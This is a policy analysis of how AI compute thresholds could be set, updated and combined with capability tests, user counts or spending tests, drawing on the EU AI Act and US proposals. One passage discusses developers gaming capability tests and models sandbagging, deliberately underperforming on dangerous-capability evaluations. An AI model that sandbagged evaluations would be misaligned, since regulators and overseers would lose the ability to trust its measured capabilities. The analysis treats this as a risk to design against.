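A compute threshold used as a filter can be set too low without doing much harm, because the extra developers only have to notify and test. Basic tests are fairly cheap. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests that regulators avoid any benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. Within those limits, the six benchmarks it proposes would cost a developer at most about $6,000 and take at most 18 working days. Thorough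 testing for dangerous abilities takes much more effort.

If a compute threshold is too high, nobody has to test the capabilities of the efficient models below it. Legislators who use the threshold only to decide which models get tested therefore have a good reason to set it lower than they would if it triggered the heaviest duties directly.

### Three ways to combine the two measures

Let C be a model's training compute, T the compute threshold, S the model's score on a capability test and L the score at which heavy duties should apply. A legislature can combine them in three ways:

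- "And": heavy duties apply if C > T and S ≥ L.
- "Or": heavy duties apply if C > T or S ≥ L.
- Presumption with rebuttal: heavy duties apply if C > T, unless the developer shows that S < L.

| Design | If T has become too low | If T has become too high | If the test is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | The test releases weak models | Strong models below T escape | The model is exempt |
| "Or" | Weak models above T keep their duties | The test catches strong models below T, if somebody runs it | Compute decides |
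| Presumption with rebuttal | Developers can free weak models one at a time | Strong models below T escape | A model above T keeps its duties |

If capability tests were perfect, an "and" rule and a presumption would cover the same models. When a model's capabilities are uncertain, an "and" rule requires the regulator to prove that the model is capable, while a presumption requires the developer to prove that it isn't. The burden of proof matters because testing is much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

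Only the "or" design can reach strong models below an outdated threshold. The California Senate's version of SB 1047 used this design, since it also covered smaller models with equivalent expected performance. But somebody has to test the models below the threshold, which brings back part of the expense that the filter was supposed to avoid.

### How the EU combines them

The EU presumes that models above its compute threshold pose systemic risk, and it has a separate power over models below the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the heavier duties still apply. The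 article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

This procedure works better for exempting a few unusual models than for correcting a threshold that has become too low for most of the models it covers. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will have passed 10^25 by the end of 2026. If the Commission wanted to supervise only the 10 to 20 most advanced, as Erben and colleagues advise, it would have to release about 60 models one by one. A single amendment raising the threshold would be much less work for everyone.

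The timing is also awkward because providers present their arguments with the notification, when a model is usually at its strongest compared with its rivals. Article 52 lets providers of individually designated models ask for reassessment, but gives no equivalent right to providers whose models are covered because of their compute. A provider could therefore keep its duties for a model that was among the leaders at notification but has since become ordinary.

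The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

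The criteria for designation, listed in *Annex XIII*, include a model's number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute, its types of input and output, its abilities and its number of users. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This makes designation far more flexible than a FLOP count. The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after a refusal.

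Designation works well for an efficient model that rivals today's leading models. It is less suited to one that only matches the leading models of 2023, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. The Commission would have to rely on the model's impact instead, even if its capabilities were as dangerous as they were in 2023.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold or exempted any above it, and a claim that it named three models in May is unconfirmed. But the Commission now has better means of checking models itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises a regulation, in force since 10 August, that sets out how providers must give the Commission access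 for evaluations and how it appoints independent experts to carry them out.

### A score for general capability

The Joint Research Centre published three companions to the study on compute thresholds, each on a different way to identify risky models. In the one on capability, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, difficult science questions, mathematics, short programming tasks, software repair and machine-learning engineering. As an illustration, they tested 33 models on the first four and combined each model's results into one score. They multiplied the fraction of tasks the model solved on each benchmark by the weight below, added the four products and subtracted 5.25.

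| Benchmark | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results that best captures how models differ. A regulator would choose a reference model on the border of what it wants to cover and use that model's score as the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99.

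To save money, developers would test in steps. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The second step would use thresholds of 40 per cent on the science questions and 45 per cent on the mathematics questions, and only models that got past both steps would need the more expensive tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe all these percentages as illustrative.

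Their example shows how differently compute and capability can sort models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 0.52. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took roughly 3 × 10^24 and scored 1.83. It did better on all four benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. Of the two, the EU's threshold covers only the Llama model, while the GPT-4o line would cover only DeepSeek-V3.

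The ranking changed little when Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise to the results or left out one of the benchmarks. But the method measures general capability, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field.

### Tests for specific dangers, and counts of users

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful output or helps with harmful tasks. The main concerns are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. He recommends classifying models by both their general capability and their harmful tendencies. He would leave the cutoff scores to an expert group, partly because many tests are still immature. Tests for cyber risks are fairly advanced, but those for manipulation and loss of control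 are at an early stage.

To limit costs, Vanschoren would first screen every model for general capability, manipulation and loss of control. Only models that did well enough, raised a warning or were meant for sensitive uses would face the detailed tests, including those on weapons and cyberattacks. A small model with modest general ability but unusual skill in biology could therefore go untested for that skill, even though Vanschoren's main argument for safety benchmarks is that general scores miss such models. Adding a short biology and cyber test to the first round would close much of this gap.

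The third study measures a model's reach, meaning the number of people who use it directly. The centre published the study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, in 2025. They are concerned with harms that come from scale, such as a political bias that has little effect on one person but may shift opinion across millions. Under their proposal, companies that offer models would report each month how many people had sent more than a minimum number of requests to each model through an app, website or programming interface. The duty to report might start at thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards systemic risk only once a model had millions of users.

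A user count stays meaningful when training becomes more efficient, but it can become outdated as more people use AI. Annex XIII already presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered businesses have access to it, and the Commission can amend that number by delegated act. A user count can't replace compute as the first filter, because nobody knows before a model's release how many users it will have. Röttger and colleagues accept that widely used models need different safeguards from highly capable ones. For instance, protecting a model from theft doesn't reduce its political bias.

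### Late, inconclusive and open to gaming

Developers can run capability tests only on a model that is at least partly trained. Heim and Koessler note that researchers' forecasts of capabilities differ widely. Regulators therefore still need compute or a similar measure to trigger duties that must apply before training, such as securing the computers involved.

A low score may also reflect a poor test. In an example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1 ranked 31st out of 33 models, below some very small ones, because it kept running out of space before answering. Its score of 50 per cent on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the error and excused it as part of a demonstration. A regulator would probably notice such an error in the results of a model as famous as R1, but perhaps not in those of an obscure one. Small changes in a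 question's wording can also change a model's answers considerably.

Even a correct test result can become outdated, because fine-tuning and similar improvements can make a model much more capable. If the Commission releases a model from its duties because of a test result, the release should lapse once the model is substantially modified.

Developers also have a motive to score badly when a high score brings duties. They can train a model to fail certain tests, choose the tests that suit them or make little effort to bring out what the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and have the regulator use its own score if it were much higher than the developer's with the same method. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, because customers would see a low score as a sign of a weak model.

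That is plausible for mathematics or programming, where companies advertise their results, but not for tests of dangerous abilities. No company gains customers by showing that its model can help make a pathogen, so a low score on such a test is good for its reputation. Regulators most need hidden questions and their own testers for these tests.

The model itself may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Rules for developers are of limited help here, because the developer may not know. This is another reason to prefer a presumption, which keeps the model's safeguards in place unless a low score is convincing, to an "and" rule, which exempts the model by default.

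### Capability lines also go out of date

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the problems and cut the tier from 50 to 43, but the increase is still very large. A regulator that set its threshold at 5 per cent in July 2025 would have covered only the very best models at the time, but by September 2026 a model could have crossed that threshold by solving three problems.

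Hobbhahn and colleagues expected benchmarks to become saturated and recommend updating both the tests and the capability thresholds every six months. They consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the highest possible score. That rule is probably too slow, because a single model at 97.6 per cent wouldn't meet it, even though the test could no longer show how much better the next model was. They used GPT-4o as the reference model for February 2025, but by July thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. If the threshold in their example had been the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 models would have reached it, compared with nine for GPT-4o.

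How often a capability threshold needs to change depends on its purpose. If the law is meant to cover the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with them, just as a frontier-relative compute threshold does. If it is meant to cover a particular danger, such as real help for an amateur who wants to make a bioweapon, the threshold can stay fixed. A model that gives such help exceeds it whether training took 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP. Lowering a compute threshold on a schedule is meant to achieve the same result, but it relies on an uncertain estimate of algorithmic progress. With a fixed capability threshold, the regulator still has to replace the test questions, since developers may train on old ones, and reconsider the threshold if society becomes better at coping with the danger.

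### Models that do unusually well for their compute

A regulator can use the two measures together to find models that an outdated compute threshold misses. For each new model, it could calculate

R = compute that other recent models needed for the same score / the model's own compute,

and review any model with a high R and a score near the frontier. For DeepSeek-V3, R would be at least 12 with Llama 3.1 405B as the comparison, since DeepSeek-V3 beat that model with about a twelfth of the compute. The regulator wouldn't need to forecast algorithmic progress. Mistakes would also be fairly cheap, because a high R would lead only to a closer look. Some models would have a high R only because their developers had trained them on the test questions, and a review with fresh questions could expose that.

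Choosing comparison models is difficult. If the regulator always compares new models with those of 2024, almost every model will eventually look unusually efficient, but if it compares them only with their contemporaries, it will miss an improvement that every developer adopts at once, because no model will stand out. A fixed capability threshold used alongside R would catch that kind of improvement. The regulator could also treat several high values of R in one year as a sign that the compute threshold needs review.

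The EU has most of the legal tools to pair compute with capability tests. The AI Office can request training compute figures for smaller general-purpose models too, and companies usually publish their benchmark results. The scientific panel could use a comparison of the two as grounds for an alert, and the Commission could then designate the model. The American state laws give regulators no similar power over models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

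The main limitation of such a review is that it starts only after training, and often after release. DeepSeek published the weights of V3, so a review could have led to duties for the company, but regulators couldn't have recalled the copies already downloaded. To act earlier, a legislature could require developers to submit compute figures and basic test results before they release any model above, say, a tenth of the main threshold. With a threshold of 10^25, that duty would have covered DeepSeek-V3.

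## Legal certainty against adaptability: the designs compared

For a compute threshold, legal certainty means that a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply to its model. Adaptability means that the threshold keeps covering the models legislators had in mind as the technology changes. A fixed threshold gives developers certainty but gradually covers the wrong models. A regulator who assesses each finished model individually can cover the right ones, but developers find out too late to plan for it.

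### Rules, standards and the date that matters

Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) separates the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. "Test every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP" is a rule, and "test every model that could be dangerous" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to write, because somebody has to do the research first, but people can follow them more easily.

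Rules are most useful when many people do the same thing often, because lawmakers have to do the research only once, as Kaplow explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). By that test, frontier AI seems better suited to a standard, since Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But training a model is expensive, and some duties have to start before anyone can test it, so developers need to know in advance whether those duties apply. With so few models, a developer could describe a planned run to the regulator and get a binding answer before starting, much as a company applies for a licence.

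Kaplow also shows that no sharp line separates the two categories. If everyone knows that judges will rely on a recent government study to decide which chemicals are hazardous, people can use the study to plan almost as they would use a rule. A regulator's published forecast of future thresholds could work the same way. A rule can also be useful without being permanent. Legislators often revise tax codes, but the codes still give taxpayers more guidance than a general instruction to pay a fair share would.

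Precise rules also help people who want to avoid them, as Kaplow notes of tax evasion. A developer who knows the exact threshold can stop training just below it, which is one reason to give a regulator power over individual models as well.

It is most useful for a developer to learn the threshold up to a year before training, when it knows the size of its own run only roughly. Erben and colleagues reconstructed a typical timeline from limited public information. In it, developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training and choose the model's design 1 to 3 months before. They run small experiments 2 to 6 weeks before, which make the compute estimate more reliable, and commit the chips in the last two weeks.

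### One model under each design

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP over three months, starting on 1 June 2026. On the earlier chip assumptions, that takes about 9,750 H100s. If training methods improve threefold a year, the model is about as capable as one that would have needed more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Suppose also that the largest run to date used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the new model used only 6 per cent as much compute.

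| Design | Threshold on 1 June 2026 | Status of the model | What the developer could know that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 10^25 | Inside | The answer, unless the legislature changed the law |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 10^26 | Outside | The answer, unless the legislature changed the law |
| Falling threefold a year from 10^26 in October 2023 | About 5 × 10^24 | Inside | The answer, and the threshold on every later date |
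| Falling from 10^26 with a measured index | Depends on the index | Inside, unless progress was slower than about 1.6-fold a year | Almost certainly the answer, even before the index came out |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | Outside | The answer, if the figure for the largest run was right |
| Delegated revision, starting from 10^25 | 10^25 until the agency changes it | Inside for now | The threshold for the next few months |
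| Presumption above 10^25, with capability tests | 10^25, followed by a test score | Inside until the developer shows otherwise | That duties would start, but not whether they would end |

A schedule with a fixed rate is as predictable for developers as a fixed number, but it can still be inaccurate. If progress was really tenfold a year, the schedule's threshold was about 25 times too high in June 2026.

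With a measured index, legal certainty depends on how far a training run is from the threshold. Researchers' main estimates of progress range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model would be covered under all of them. A developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP would have been much less sure, because its model would be covered if progress was sixfold a year but not if it was threefold.

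Under the design that sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, only a correction to the leader's compute figure could have brought the model into scope over the summer. If the regulator halved that figure to 2.5 × 10^26, a change no larger than the difference between the two usual counting methods, the threshold would fall to 2.5 × 10^25 and the smaller developer would owe duties because another developer's figure had changed.

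Delegated revision gives a developer a short period of certainty. In the EU, Parliament and the Council normally have at least three months to object to a new threshold, so a developer starting a training run on 1 June could be fairly confident that the 10^25 threshold would last until the run ended. It couldn't know what the Commission would do afterwards. The recommended increase to 10^26 would have put the model below the threshold, but a company that counted on it would still be waiting in December. Kaplow argues more generally that an expected change that doesn't happen also creates winners and losers.

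Capability tests give developers the least legal certainty. Erben and colleagues doubt that a developer can easily show before training that a model poses no systemic risk, because the model doesn't exist yet and the developer could at most point to similar existing models. Under a presumption, the developer at least knows to prepare. If the heavier duties applied only to models with both high compute and a high score, the developer would start training without those duties and might learn at the end that it should have secured the run from the beginning.

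### Notice, projections and emergencies

Training runs usually last two to six months, so six months' notice of a lower threshold protects nearly all runs already under way. Protecting the planning stage as well would require up to 18 months' notice. If progress is threefold each year, a threshold based on 18-month-old evidence is about five times too high, unless the regulator allows for expected progress.

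Legislators can shorten the notice period by fixing each run's threshold on the day the developer commits its chips and notifies the regulator. A change during training would then apply only to the next run, so the notice would need to cover only planning. This protection should expire, because otherwise a developer could register a run early and keep adding to it for years. A one-year limit seems reasonable, since Erben and colleagues report a view that single runs are unlikely ever to last longer. Some developers may move to continuous training, which has no clear start date. For them, the study suggests basing notification on when the company commits to a training plan that will pass the threshold within a set time, and a law could fix the threshold on that date as well.

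A higher threshold needs no such protection. It removes duties, so it can apply at once, even to models in training.

Notice should also cover changes to the counting method. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regular updates to accounting standards as well as thresholds. If a new standard counted the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP used to generate synthetic data, the example model's total would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above an unchanged threshold of 5 × 10^25.

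Published projections tell most developers whether the threshold will cover their planned runs, but leave a few uncertain. Suppose the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in late 2025 and projected a range of 4 to 5 × 10^26 for a year later. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have known that it fell below the threshold, but one planning a run of 4.5 × 10^26 for late 2026 would not have known whether it would be covered. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI argue that compute thresholds are fairly clear because runs often differ from them by orders of magnitude. That is generally true, although developers who know where the threshold will be have a reason to plan runs close to it.

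With a minimum interval between changes, say six months, developers know how long the current threshold is guaranteed to last. But a mistaken threshold also stays in force for that long, which is why Erben and colleagues would combine the interval with an emergency procedure. The emergency power has to be narrow, or developers cannot rely on the interval. A law could allow the power only on evidence of a specific danger, limit it to requiring notification and testing, and let the change lapse unless the regulator confirms it through the ordinary procedure.

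### What earlier models should be excused from

Completely exempting earlier models would avoid surprising their developers, but developers who expect an exemption have less reason to take a model's possible dangers into account. Kaplow's work on legal transitions helps explain why. He imagines a firm whose product has a 50 per cent chance of being banned if it turns out to be dangerous. If the firm expects no compensation or exemption, it will invest less in the product, and this caution is useful because it reflects the possible danger.

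A developer who knows that its 2026 model will be permanently exempt has little reason to prepare for models like it proving dangerous. A better rule would exempt earlier models only from duties their developers can no longer perform, such as notifying the regulator before training or securing the training run. Duties that can begin at any time, such as reporting serious incidents or guarding the model's weights, could apply to old models after a delay. The EU took a similar approach when it gave providers of models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply.

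The law also needs a way to release old models from certain duties. Arnold and Bernardo suggest doing this if people no longer use a model, or if it hasn't materially contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment. The law would have to settle who decides, on what evidence, and whether the release is permanent.

### A combined design

These tools fit together. Suppose a legislature had wanted in October 2023 to keep covering whatever 10^26 FLOP could produce at that time, and had passed a law with these provisions:

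1. The threshold falls threefold every October, down to a floor.
2. Each January, the regulator publishes its evidence on algorithmic progress and a projected range for the next two years. It can also replace the coming October's figure with another, giving reasons, but can't go more than fivefold below the current threshold.
3. A run keeps the threshold that applied when the developer committed its chips and notified the regulator, for up to a year.
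4. A developer above the threshold has to notify, secure the run and test the model. Heavier duties follow unless the developer shows that the model's capabilities are low.
5. In an emergency, the regulator can lower the threshold at once, but only to require notification and testing, and the change lapses after six months.
6. Earlier models are exempt from duties their developers can no longer perform, and the regulator can bring individual dangerous models into scope.

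The example developer might have begun planning in June 2025, when the threshold was 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above its planned run. The regulator's deadline for changing the October 2025 figure had passed in January, so the developer already knew that the threshold would be 1.1 × 10^25 when training started. It could plan a full year ahead on being covered by the law. Under this calendar, developers always know the threshold for at least the next nine months. They wouldn't know in advance whether the heavier duties would remain, because that depends on the tests.

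The automatic fall in the threshold matters because regulators often do nothing. For more than two years the European Commission has had the power to revise its threshold, and it hasn't used it. Under this design, developers would get a new number every October even if the regulator didn't act. In the United States, a regulator would need to start work on any replacement figure long before January, because rulemaking can take more than a year. Replacements would therefore be rare, and the default rate would usually set the threshold.

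That makes the fivefold limit riskier than it looks. Suppose the regulator finds in January 2026 that progress has been tenfold a year since 2023. The right threshold for October 2026 would be 10^23, but the lowest the limit allows is 2.2 × 10^24, which is 22 times too high. A year later the threshold would be 44 times too high. If progress stays faster than the limit allows for, the regulator never catches up, however good its evidence. The legislature could let the regulator exceed the limit once to reset the threshold, after a fuller procedure and longer notice. Developers of small models would lose some certainty, but only if the evidence had changed a great deal.

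A legislature that prefers to track the frontier could keep most of these provisions but replace the first with a threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Changes would need less notice, since the threshold would normally only rise. The example model would then fall outside the law. The combined design can therefore serve either purpose, but the legislature still has to choose between them.

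### The case for dropping compute thresholds

Some critics think no method of updating can make compute a good measure for regulation. The American policy researcher Dean Ball made an early version of this argument in 2024 in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. American law regulates banks differently according to their capital, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that developers already want to reduce, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Ball also objected both to raising the threshold and to leaving it fixed. If it rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he thought already took safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability. If it stays fixed, it eventually covers much of the industry. He would have kept compute thresholds only for reporting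 requirements at the frontier.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that self-adjusting thresholds still regulate individual models. Companies change their models' weights almost weekly, so it is increasingly unclear what counts as one model. Caputo (2025) sees a similar problem in signs that larger pre-training runs are reaching their limits, since regulators would then lose their rough guide to what the next model can do.

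Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even a skilled agency that regularly revised its threshold would be adjusting a measure that tracks capability less and less well, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and from compute spent while answering questions. The link will weaken further if AI systems start discovering more efficient designs. Counting also gets harder. Regulators would have to decide whether to count repeated work twice when a developer restarts a failed training run from a saved copy. They would also have to decide whether a new model trained below the threshold inherits the duties of a covered model that invented its design.

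Other risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, or run hundreds of small models, each below the threshold, together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous abilities, because such laws give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. That objection applies to capability tests that developers run themselves, and it supports using compute or some other simple measure to decide who has to test.

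They propose regulating the company instead. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to do so this year. A company knows its own budget, so it can be highly certain whether it is covered before any training run begins. They also expect the leading companies to change much more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update the figure less often.

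A company could buy all 9,750 chips in the example model for roughly $300 million at 2025 prices and still be exempt if it spent less than $700 million on the rest of its research. DeepSeek reportedly spent under $6 million on the final run for the model behind R1, so the test would have covered the company only if it had spent nearly $1 billion on other research. Ball's own complaint about a rising compute threshold, that smaller companies soon match the leaders, also applies to a spending test. The test would also cover more companies if budgets grew across the industry. If budgets doubled every year, a company spending $100 million on AI research would pass $1 billion in a little over three years.

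Defenders of compute thresholds accept that compute is a crude measure but argue that the alternatives have problems too. Transformer's article argues that spending and user numbers are even less closely related to a model's performance, and that regulators can measure many of the alternatives only after release. Testing every new model directly would be more accurate, but according to the article the cost would probably ruin many startups. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. On the objection about compute used to answer questions, Arnold and Bernardo argue that when two models use the same amount of it, the one with more training compute still tends to perform better. They therefore prefer compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds for developers,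 at least for now.

A third group of proposals would keep regular updates but shift from compute to capability. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, considers training compute a workable proxy but wants definitions that focus on capability and change over time. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write such a definition and update it regularly. This definition would adapt well, but developers couldn't apply it to a model before building it unless the Center also published an estimate of how much compute the defined capabilities require.

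The critics' argument is strongest against laws that let compute alone decide who bears the heaviest duties, and against limiting duties to individual models. It is weaker against using compute to decide whom to examine first, which Ball partly accepted in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan also allow a mixed approach in which one large model brings the whole company under the law. California's SB 53 comes close to this, because the largest developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a safety framework. Under such a law, the exact status of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP matters much less if its developer has also trained a larger one. If it is the developer's largest model, the threshold still decides whether the company has any duties.
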